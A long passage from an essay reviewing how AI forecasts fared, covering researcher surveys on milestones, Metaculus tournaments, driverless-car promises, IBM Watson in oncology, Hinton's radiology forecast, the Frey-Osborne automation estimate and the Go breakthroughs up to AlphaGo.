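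AI had already reached some of the milestones when the researchers answered. Pluribus, a poker program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, had beaten top professionals in 2019, yet the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. Alexander dated two others, writing simple Python programs and sorting unfamiliar images, to 2021, but the researchers expected both in 2025.

Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so interpreted the question as asking for something harder. Alexander countered this well by pointing to five other milestones that no program had publicly reached when the researchers answered. ChatGPT, released within four months of the survey, met all five. They were already feasible under the survey's definition, since a leading laboratory could obviously reach them within a year. The researchers' median estimates for reaching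 them ranged from four to ten years.

The count of nine may be too low. Alexander's table for the 2016 survey lists speech transcription and rebuilding a filmed scene from a new angle as achieved, but his table for the 2022 survey lists both as still open. If he had counted them as achieved in both tables, the 2022 survey would have eleven early arrivals.

Alexander's explanation is that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds reasonable. "Six years" might mean "hard, but people are making progress", whatever year they are asked. If the event then happens in 2023, those who said "six years" in 2016 look much wiser than those who said it in 2022. The typical predicted date slipped by three years in the six years between the two surveys, half as much as it would have if people had kept giving the same number of years.

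The answers do look like round guesses. In 2016 the median was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones, and in 2022 it was exactly five years for 16. But these figures also count against the simple form of the theory, because the forecasts for most tasks expected in 2026 slipped by only about a year. The large slips were mainly for tasks that had seemed very close in 2016, such as laundry and Angry Birds, and whose forecast dates had already passed by 2022.

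### Every task or every job

In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. Most respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined date was 2061. Others estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply (full automation of labour), and their combined date was 2138.

A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the first event can't come before the second. Most of the 77-year gap therefore looks like a framing effect, a change in answers caused only by a question's wording. The contrast is even stranger when the answers are given as probabilities. AI Impacts reports that respondents gave a median 10 percent chance that machines could do every task within twenty years, and a median 0.01 percent chance that they could do every job.

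A smaller framing effect appeared in nearly all the questions. Respondents who were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task typically said 40. Others, who were asked how likely this was within 40 years, typically said 30 percent.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2022 survey together with a much larger one from October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and jobs, but they point out that the questions differed in two ways besides their definitions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about all jobs, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of one of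 the last jobs to be automated. This last step probably made them think of obstacles that "every task" did not bring to mind.

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

(The later paper gives 2136 for the 2016 figure on jobs, without explaining the difference.)

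For the 2023 survey, the team invited authors from six publication venues instead of two. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 of them replied, a response rate of 15 percent. The forecast date for every task had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Over the next year or so, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, while the date for every job moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The two forecasts were still 69 years apart. Because the wording stayed the same and the authors from the added venues held similar views, the shift towards earlier dates is more trustworthy than the dates themselves.

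This was still the most recent large survey of AI researchers when Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field in early 2026. Grace had written in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", replying to AlexChalk in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

### The milestones at the end of 2026

The fifteen milestones with a median forecast of ten years were due in mid-2026. AI had reached six of them by 2023 on both gradings. The other nine include reading aloud like a voice actor, assembling any Lego set and writing a hit song. Levermore and Alexander graded these "no" in 2023, and AI has probably reached some of them since.

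The clearest changes since 2023 are in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam papers, where the best human score was 90. The median forecast in the 2016 survey for matching the best entrants was 2051. For proving theorems worthy of a top journal, it was 2066. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result is far above the standard of a top journal, but the milestone also required the machine to work on its own, come up with the theorems itself and do all this routinely. Alpöge guided the approach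 until near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), so a strict grader might give only partial credit.

The table shows 20 of the 32 milestones. The dates from the 2016 survey are the median answers of respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities. Levermore and Alexander graded these same answers.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Reached? | Source for the outcome |
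|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 | Alexander; *Forecasting AI Progress* |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 | Alexander; Levermore |
| Sort unfamiliar images into classes | 2020–21 | 2025 | 2021 | Alexander |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2021 | 2025 | Not by 2023 | Alexander; Levermore |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 | Alexander; Levermore |
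| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 | Alexander |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 | Alexander; Levermore |
| Handle telephone banking as well as a person | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 | Alexander; Levermore |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2023 | 2027 | Not by 2023 | Alexander; Levermore |
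| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 | Alexander; Levermore disagreed in February 2023 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 | Alexander |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 | Alexander |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 | Alexander |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | 2020, disputed | *Forecasting AI Progress*; Alexander and Levermore disagree |
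| Read aloud like a voice actor | 2026 | 2027 | Not by 2023 | Alexander; Levermore |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | Not by 2023 | Alexander; Levermore |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2026 | 2032 | Not by 2023 | Alexander; Levermore |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 2046 | 2032 | Not by 2023 | Alexander; Levermore |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 | DeepSeek |
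| Prove theorems worthy of a top journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026, if people may pose the problems and guide the work | Lean and Mathlib communities |

By early 2023, Levermore had noticed that AI was progressing faster than forecast in text and code, and slower in games and robotics. Mathematics now clearly belongs with text and code. The late milestones in these gradings were overdue by a few years, while the two mathematical ones came about 26 and 40 years early, so counting early and late milestones hides how lopsided the errors are.

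The researchers seem to have judged how hard a task would be for AI by how hard it is for people. Few people could win the Putnam competition, but almost anyone can fold a shirt. Several of the overdue tasks also limit the machine's practice, for example to twenty minutes with an Atari game. Deep learning's successes mostly came from enormous amounts of training, so these tasks tested it where it was weakest.

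The 2022 respondents look better on this evidence than Alexander's grading suggests. They failed to notice what AI could already do, but they had moved the Putnam date 24 years earlier, to 2027, and the date for publishable theorems 29 years earlier. Those revisions corrected most of the largest errors of 2016.

### Forecasters competing for prizes

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, a website where users publish forecasts and are scored when the answer is known. Because these users practise forecasting, they might be expected to do better than researchers who fill in a form once. The tournament had 111 questions with prize money attached, and by June 2023 Metaculus had resolved 69 of them unambiguously. Prieto (2023) analysed the site's combined forecasts in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*.

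About 70 percent of the forecasts beat a guess that treated every outcome in the allowed range as equally likely, but the average margin was small. On a logarithmic scale where such a guess scores zero and higher is better, the tournament averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this kind on the site. The AI questions may have been harder.

The forecasts were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic overall, but only because errors in opposite directions balanced out. Forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare AI systems, and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers. Prieto warned that some of the measures other than benchmarks had little to do with AI. The questions on computing power, for instance, relied partly on a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.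 The errors are therefore weak evidence that AI's abilities advance faster than its effects on the world.

Experienced forecasters also kept changing their predicted date for general AI. Alexander followed a long-running Metaculus question about when a program would pass several tests, including a school-leaving exam and a video game. The forecast moved from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, then moved later again. It became sharply earlier in April 2022, when Google published a paper whose results mostly confirmed an existing trend.

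Experts have continued to underestimate AI progress on benchmarks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 33 percent of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that figure soon after the survey closed, although the problem set changes over time and later versions may be harder.

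There is little evidence that people who forecast near-term progress well also know when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the dates researchers gave for the milestones and the dates they gave for human-level AI.

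The long-range dates have also stayed far apart. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median expert answer of 2050 among those who assumed it would happen this century. That is three years later than the 2023 survey's date for machines that do every task, including physical ones.

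## Promises with dates: driverless cars, IBM Watson, radiology and jobs

During the 2010s, companies announced many dates for AI products. Unlike researchers answering a survey, who lose nothing if they are wrong, these companies had customers and investors to impress. Four claims from the decade are often cited as examples of AI hype: that cars would drive themselves by about 2020, that IBM's Watson would transform cancer care, that deep learning would soon outdo radiologists, and that computers threatened 47 percent of American jobs. The cars came years late, and Watson failed in medicine. The radiology forecast was wrong about jobs but better supported on accuracy, and the 47 percent figure was not a forecast of job losses.

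### What people promised about driverless cars

In September 2012 California's governor, Jerry Brown, visited Google to sign a law that let companies test self-driving cars on public roads with a person at the wheel. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience, "You can count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience the technology. He expected many Google employees to try the cars within a year and the public to get them "several years after that", according to Mountain View Voice's *Governor visits Google, signs bill to OK driverless cars* (2012).

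Later promises were bolder. Mitchell quotes three of those in the table, from the Guardian, Business Insider and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk.

| Date | Who | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | People will be able to experience self-driving cars | 2017 | A few trial passengers by then; a driverless service open to the public in 2020 |
| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's car project | Urmson's team is committed to sparing his 11-year-old son a driving licence | Late 2019 | Missed |
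| 2015 | Guardian headline | "From 2020 you will become a permanent backseat driver" | 2020 | Missed |
| 2016 | Business Insider | "10 million self-driving cars will be on the road" | 2020 | Missed, unless driver-assistance features count |
| August 2016 | Ford | A car with no steering wheel or pedals, in large numbers, for ride-hailing | 2021 | Missed; Ford's self-driving partner closed in 2022 |
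| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Missed |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Postponed; the company stopped funding them in 2024 |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | "over a million cars with full self-driving" | 2020 | About 1,300 robotaxis in December 2026 |

Brin's prediction missed by the least and arguably came true. In 2015 Google let a blind man, Steve Mahan, ride alone through Austin in one of its cars. By 2017 the car project, now a separate company called Waymo, was driving selected volunteers around the suburbs of Phoenix, usually with an employee in the driver's seat. Brin was right if "people" means a few people, but anyone who wanted a ride had to wait until October 2020, when Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

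The Business Insider figure also depends on a definition. Its research arm counted any car that could accelerate, brake and steer with limited or no help from the driver, which would include many ordinary cars with good cruise control. The forecast may well have come true by that definition, but few readers of the headline would have understood it that way.

Musk's 2019 promise is harder to defend. Tesla has since sold well over a million cars and offers their owners software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but "supervised" means the driver has to keep watching the road. Musk had also described a fleet that could work as taxis.

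The experts Weintraub cited in 2010 were less optimistic, and correctly thought that self-driving cars were at least eight years from ordinary streets.

### Driverless cars in late 2026

Driverless taxis are now an ordinary way to travel in parts of some American cities. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, counted 15 US cities with a Waymo service at the end of October. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. It gave about 400,000 a week in February 2026 and 500,000 a week in March, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

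Even the number of cities Waymo serves depends a little on the definition, because in some places it carried a limited group of riders for weeks or months before it let everyone in. San Diego and Tampa opened to some riders on 1 September, but "anyone" there could download the app and hail a car only from mid-October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The investor-research site Sacra gives 14 cities for early November.

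Waymo still makes dated promises. In its *2025 year in review* (2025), the company said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but it will probably miss that target. Sacra's figure for November is still only "more than 500,000". *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses better data, from California's regulator, to calculate a record of about 357,000 rides a week there in September, just 8 percent above the April peak. At that level, Waymo would need about 640,000 rides a week from other states to reach a million. Waymo also said in February that it would expand into more than 20 additional cities during the year, and by the end of October it had added about nine.

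These misses are smaller than those of the 2010s. A company that forecast a million rides a week and reached half a million was too optimistic, but it has a working product.

It is unclear whether Waymo is profitable. Hong reported that its division of Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division includes other ventures, so these figures don't isolate Waymo's losses. But Hubbard found that Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9 percent of the miles they drove in California that quarter, up from 41.1 percent in the previous one.

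Tesla is further behind. It began carrying passengers in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars and a human supervisor in each. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) reports that it had more than 1,300 vehicles by December 2026, most in Texas and Florida. Tesla did not make clear whether the 10 million miles in that title include supervised driving. The unsupervised total is surely much smaller, since *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla had only passed one million unsupervised miles by 3 September.

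The meaning of "unsupervised" also varies. James uses it for cars with no safety monitor inside. In mid-2026 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that Tesla's driverless taxis all had a person either in the car or following in another one. A taxi followed by a chase car could therefore meet James's definition but not Brooks's. In August, Bonk (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet was probably now running on its own.

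### Why the cars were late

Most driving is easy, so a car that can handle a normal day on a normal street looks nearly finished. It still has to handle rare events, such as a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, which together happen all the time. Engineers can't list these events in advance, and a deep network is least reliable in situations unlike its training data.

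In March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified Herzberg at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time the label changed, it discarded its earlier tracking of her movement. The safety driver was not watching the road.

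Because fatal crashes are rare, it also takes a long time to prove that driverless cars are safe. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, its chance of driving n miles with no deaths would be roughly e^(−1.09n/100,000,000). That chance falls to 5 percent, the usual threshold for ruling out luck, at about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

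Anyone could have done this calculation in 2016, and it should have made people doubt the 2020 dates. Waymo had covered just over 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026. Crashes that cause serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they allow a comparison with human drivers sooner. *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas* (Popa, 2026) repeats Waymo's claim that its cars are involved in 94 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

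A driverless car that works in one city needs more preparation before it can work in another. In 2012 Google's cars already relied on a database collected by manually driven cars, according to Claims Journal's *California Governor Gives Green Light to Driverless Cars* (2012). Fourteen years later Waymo still spent months mapping the streets of Las Vegas before it opened there. It also plans to start in Germany with mapping and tests by specialist drivers, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). A forecaster who saw a good demonstration in California and imagined the same car everywhere was leaving out this work. The work seems to be getting faster, since Waymo opened in four American cities in the first half of September 2026.

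The cars also still need human help. Brooks describes three groups of helpers at Waymo: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers who come to close doors left open. In California, the remote staff dealt with 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026, about four for every hundred rides, or one every 200 miles. Brooks calls this a "watered down system" compared with the cars that companies promised. That seems a fair comment on the promises, although passengers may not care. The helpers probably let Waymo launch before its software could handle everything, but their work grows as the cars drive more, because Hubbard found that the number of stops rises with the miles driven, including miles without passengers.

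Waymo has also pulled back at times, as in May 2026, when it took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents. It began to return at the end of July. One accident did far more damage to Cruise, the driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up on the taxis a year later.

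Companies often blame regulators for delays, and in London they do so with some justification. Waymo planned to start a commercial service there in September 2026. The service needs a safety listing for the vehicle, a passenger permit and the consent of Transport for London, and as of late August it had none of them. A director at Transport for London had said in July, "I do not think we are in a rush to get the guidelines out". But regulation does little to explain the missed American dates. California had allowed testing since 2012, Arizona had hardly any rules, and in 2020 no company had a car ready to drive itself around most of the country.

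### IBM Watson in medicine

Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy! in February 2011. Within days, IBM and Nuance, a speech-recognition company, announced a plan to use Watson to help doctors with diagnosis and treatment, and said they expected the first commercial products in 18 to 24 months. IBM met this schedule in February 2013, when it unveiled products for cancer treatment and insurance approvals, though it had developed them with other partners, the insurer WellPoint and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

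The larger claims had no deadline. In October 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston announced that it was using Watson in its mission to end cancer, starting with leukaemia. Mitchell quotes a top IBM executive claiming that Watson needed only seconds to read every medical text in existence.

MD Anderson's tool was supposed to read patients' records, compare them with the research literature and suggest treatments. IBM's first contract, in 2012, was for $2.4 million. After twelve extensions, IBM's fees had reached $39.2 million and the project's total cost was $62.1 million, not counting the hospital's own staff. Auditors from the University of Texas System published these figures in late 2016, and Herper (2017) brought them to wide attention in the Forbes article *MD Anderson Benches IBM Watson In Setback For Artificial Intelligence In Medicine*. By then the hospital had switched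 to a new electronic records system that the tool did not work with, and no doctor was using the tool in routine care.

The auditors examined how MD Anderson bought and paid for the system, and explicitly gave no opinion on its scientific basis or abilities. People often cite the audit as proof that the technology didn't work, but a badly run hospital project could have wasted as much money on good software.

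The better evidence on the quality of Watson's advice concerns Watson for Oncology, the product of the work with Memorial Sloan Kettering. Ross and Swetlitz (2018), writing for the medical news site STAT, obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. For one invented lung cancer patient who was already bleeding severely, Watson suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The hospital said that this advice had come up during testing. The documents also showed that doctors had trained the system mostly on invented patients, from 635 cases for lung cancer down to 106 for ovarian cancer. So Watson was learning the preferences of a few specialists in New York rather than drawing on all the world's medical texts.

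Published studies mostly measured how often Watson agreed with local doctors. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) compared it with a panel of cancer specialists in Bengaluru, India, on 638 breast cancer cases and found 93 percent agreement. The research team included IBM employees. Zhou and colleagues (2019) made the same comparison for several cancers in China. They found 96 percent agreement for ovarian cancer but 12 percent for stomach cancer, which Chinese doctors commonly treat differently from American doctors.

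Neither number measures how good the advice was. Watson could have been right when it disagreed with the doctors, and it would have been useless to them if it always agreed. Testing the advice would have required giving it to some patients' doctors and not to others', then comparing how the patients fared. IBM sold Watson to hospitals in several countries without such a trial. Its claims about Watson were hype under the definition used here, because the evidence available at the time did not support them.

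*Jeopardy!* was a poor guide to how Watson would perform in the clinic, because a quiz clue has one right answer that somebody has usually written down. In the clinic, patients' notes are full of abbreviations and gaps, two good oncologists may recommend different treatments, and the research needed to choose between them often doesn't exist.

IBM spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies. In January 2022 it agreed to sell most of the resulting business, Watson Health, to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for just over $1 billion. The new owner renamed it Merative. IBM revived part of the name in 2023 for watsonx, a set of tools that companies use to build their own AI systems.

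### Hinton on radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had won the ImageNet contest four years earlier, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get far more experience, though he added that "it might be ten years."

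People who quote the forecast usually leave out the last remark, which moves the deadline from November 2021 to November 2026. Both dates have now passed without the forecast coming true, but the remark shows that Hinton was a little less certain than he appears in most retellings.

The advice about training was bad. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, 2025) reports that American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025 and vacancies were at an all-time high. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000 that year, about 48 percent more than in 2015. The New York Times article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reported that the Mayo Clinic, one of the largest American hospital groups, had more than 400 radiologists, up 55 percent since 2016.

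Training a radiologist in the United States takes about five years after medical school. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice, the supply of new radiologists would have run out in the early 2020s, during a shortage.

The forecast about accuracy needs a separate assessment, because a machine can read scans better than a radiologist without replacing one. This forecast did quite well on some narrow tasks. Within the five years, McKinney and colleagues (2020), in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, had six American radiologists read 500 mammograms and found that Google's system outperformed all six. But the radiologists were working under test conditions, with no colleagues to consult, and knew that no patient depended on their answers.

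Lång and colleagues (2023) tested such a system in a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women undergoing routine screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the trial's AI group, the system decided which scans needed both radiologists and which needed only one, so a radiologist still read every scan. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per thousand women in this group, against 5.1 with the normal method, and the radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do.

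Other tools did worse at hospitals they hadn't been trained on. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and in three of five comparisons it performed significantly worse on images from other hospitals. The network had partly learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, which helps predict pneumonia if one hospital has many more pneumonia patients than another but is not a sign of disease in the lungs.

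By Mousa's count, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology, about three quarters of all the medical AI devices it had approved. Most of these products do one thing, such as flagging a possible stroke, and a company can often get clearance by showing that its product is about as good as an existing one. The total therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a radiologist's whole job.

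One study that Mousa cites found that radiologists spent only 36 percent of their working time reading images. They spent the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI makes each scan quicker to read, hospitals may also order more scans, which is roughly what happened when they replaced film with digital images.

Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His claim to have meant only image analysis is hard to reconcile with telling people to stop training radiologists. He may prove right about the direction, but no one can check the prediction now that it has no date.

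### The 47 percent

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that about 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of "computerisation", the best-known statistic in the debate. Frey and Osborne started from the recent successes of machine learning, including Google's self-driving cars. They pointed out that in 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had used turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of something very hard to automate. Google had cars on public roads six years later, so the sceptics had made a bad forecast too.

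Frey and Osborne took 702 occupations from an American government database that scores each one on the abilities it requires. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged by hand whether computers could do all the tasks in 70 of these occupations, given enough data and the best equipment of the time, and marked each 1 for yes or 0 for no.

They then picked nine of the database's scores that measured what they thought computers were bad at. Three measured dexterity and working in cramped spaces, two measured creativity, and four measured social skills such as persuasion and caring for others. They trained a statistical model, called a Gaussian process classifier, to predict the 70 labels from the nine scores. The model gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, which was close to 1 if the occupation resembled those labelled automatable. Telemarketers got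 0.99 and recreational therapists 0.003.

Finally, Frey and Osborne called every occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more "high risk" and found that these occupations employed 47 percent of all workers.

A probability of 0.9 therefore means that the model gives a 90 percent chance that the occupation belongs with those the experts labelled automatable, not that 90 percent of its workers will lose their jobs. The total also depends heavily on the cut-off, since an occupation at 0.69 adds nobody and one at 0.70 adds everyone who works in it. All the estimates are based on 70 judgements by experts on machine learning rather than on the occupations.

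The paper sets no deadline either, putting the change at "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". It also says, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and explains that the number would depend on wages, regulation and public resistance as well as technology.

Newspapers reported the number but left out most of this. In January 2014 the Economist wrote that according to the study "47% of today's jobs could be automated in the next two decades". The "could" is accurate, but the study did not specify the number of years. In 2015 the BBC published an online calculator, *Will a robot take your job?*, which gave readers a percentage for their occupation, based on British figures by the same researchers. Anyone who saw 90 percent would naturally have taken it as the chance of being replaced. The researchers bear some responsibility too, since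 a table that ranks 702 occupations to two or more significant figures looks a lot like a forecast.

*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016), the main reply, objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. The original study gave bookkeeping clerks a risk of 98 percent, but in a large international survey only about a quarter of people in that line of work said they did it without any teamwork or face-to-face contact. Arntz and colleagues estimated each worker's risk from the tasks that worker reported in the survey. With the same 70 percent cut-off, the share of American jobs at high risk fell to 9 percent.

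A hypothetical occupation of 100 clerks shows how the number can fall so far. If the occupation as a whole is given a risk of 98 percent, all 100 clerks count as high risk. If the clerks are rated separately, the 24 who do purely routine work might stay at 98 percent, while the other 76, who spend part of the day with clients, get 60 percent each. Only 24 then count as high risk, although the average risk has dropped only to about 69 percent. So part of the gap between 47 and 9 comes from how the cut-off treats a spread of values, rather than from disagreement about what computers can do. The lower estimate also isn't independent, because Arntz and colleagues took their starting probabilities from Frey and Osborne, so if the original labels were wrong, both numbers are wrong.

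Some of the 2013 model's estimates look less plausible now. It estimated a 79 percent probability of automation for truck drivers, but only about 5 percent for mathematicians and about 4 percent for writers. The last two were low because the model treated originality as an obstacle for computers. AI has since made some of its largest advances in mathematics and writing.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 136 million people on American payrolls in 2013 and about 156 million in 2023, so anyone who expected half of all jobs to vanish within a decade was wrong. Frey and Osborne had not predicted such a loss, and almost no employment figure could have counted against their work, so the increase neither refutes nor supports it.

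### How these cases came to be famous

People remember these four because they went wrong, or seemed to. Hardly anyone mentions IBM's 2011 promise to have a medical product on sale within two years, which it kept, or the experts who in 2010 expected self-driving cars to take at least eight years. A list of famous misses would look much the same whether companies missed one deadline in ten or nine in ten, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. That would require collecting every dated promise from a given period, including the dull ones, before knowing how they turned out.

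The cases are better evidence about causes, because the details of a failure can be examined, such as the miles needed to prove a car safe or the network that recognised hospitals instead of pneumonia. Even this evidence is biased. Rare road situations and hospital record systems are blamed for delays because somebody investigated the delays, but products that arrived on time may have faced similar obstacles that nobody had a reason to write about.

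## Abilities that came sooner than forecast: Go, language and mathematics

While carmakers missed their dates, AI did several things sooner than people expected. A program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, eight years earlier than a leading Go programmer had guessed. Language models mastered a test of common sense in 2019, three years after every entrant in a contest did badly. In November 2026, a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Metaculus forecasters still expected around 2035.

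Of these cases, mathematics is the strongest evidence that forecasters were too cautious, because people made numerical forecasts and missed by a wide margin. The evidence is weaker for Go, where two experts had the timing roughly right, and for the common-sense test, which hardly anyone put a date on.

### What Go experts expected

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Three developers of a Go program, Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto, explained in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* why the method that had won at chess did not work in Go. A chess program lists the possible moves, the replies to them and so on, then scores the position at the end of each sequence. A player has about 40 possible moves per turn in chess but can have more than 250 in Go, and a game of Go lasts much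 longer. Scoring a position is harder still, because the worth of a Go stone depends on all the other stones on the board, whereas a chess program can add up the value of the pieces.

Around 2005, programmers found a way to avoid scoring positions at all. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program tries a move, plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, and repeats this many times. If 73 percent of the random games after move A end in a win, compared with 54 percent after move B, A looks better, and the program spends more of its remaining time on A. The method requires no knowledge of Go beyond the rules.

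This worked surprisingly well. In 2009 one such program beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's top players, on a small 9 by 9 board. On the full board, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a top professional when given a four-stone head start, so it was about as good as a very strong amateur.

In May 2014 Wired published a long report by Alan Levinovitz whose headline called Go the game "That Computers Still Can't Win" (American Go E-Journal, *Wired Magazine on "The Mystery of Go"*, 2014). Levinovitz asked Coulom when a program would win without a head start. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. Ten years was a sensible estimate, because programs had improved quickly after 2005 but had then slowed down.

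Other experts expected it sooner. Schaeffer told IEEE Spectrum that a win over the grand masters might come soon, though ten years earlier he had not expected one in his lifetime. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, had written in 2007 that a champion-level Go machine could exist within ten years.

### AlphaGo

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil in a private match in London. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the program the following January in *AlphaGo*. Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players alive, agreed to a five-game match against it in March. He predicted that he would lose one game at most, but he lost four.

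AlphaGo still used tree search, but two deep neural networks guided it. One learned to predict the next move from 30 million positions in games between strong human players, and was right 57 percent of the time. This let the search concentrate on a few plausible moves instead of 250. The other network estimated who would win from a given position. It learned to do this from games the program played against itself, so nobody had to write rules for scoring positions, which earlier programmers had failed to do.

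The version that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, far more than Coulom had. But the hardware used during play probably wasn't the most important factor. Scientific American reported at the time that a version on a single machine had lost only one of 495 games against Crazy Stone, Zen and other leading programs. In 2017 a successor that had learned entirely from its own games, and also ran on one machine, beat the 2016 version in all 100 games they played. Training these networks, however, took an enormous amount of computation.

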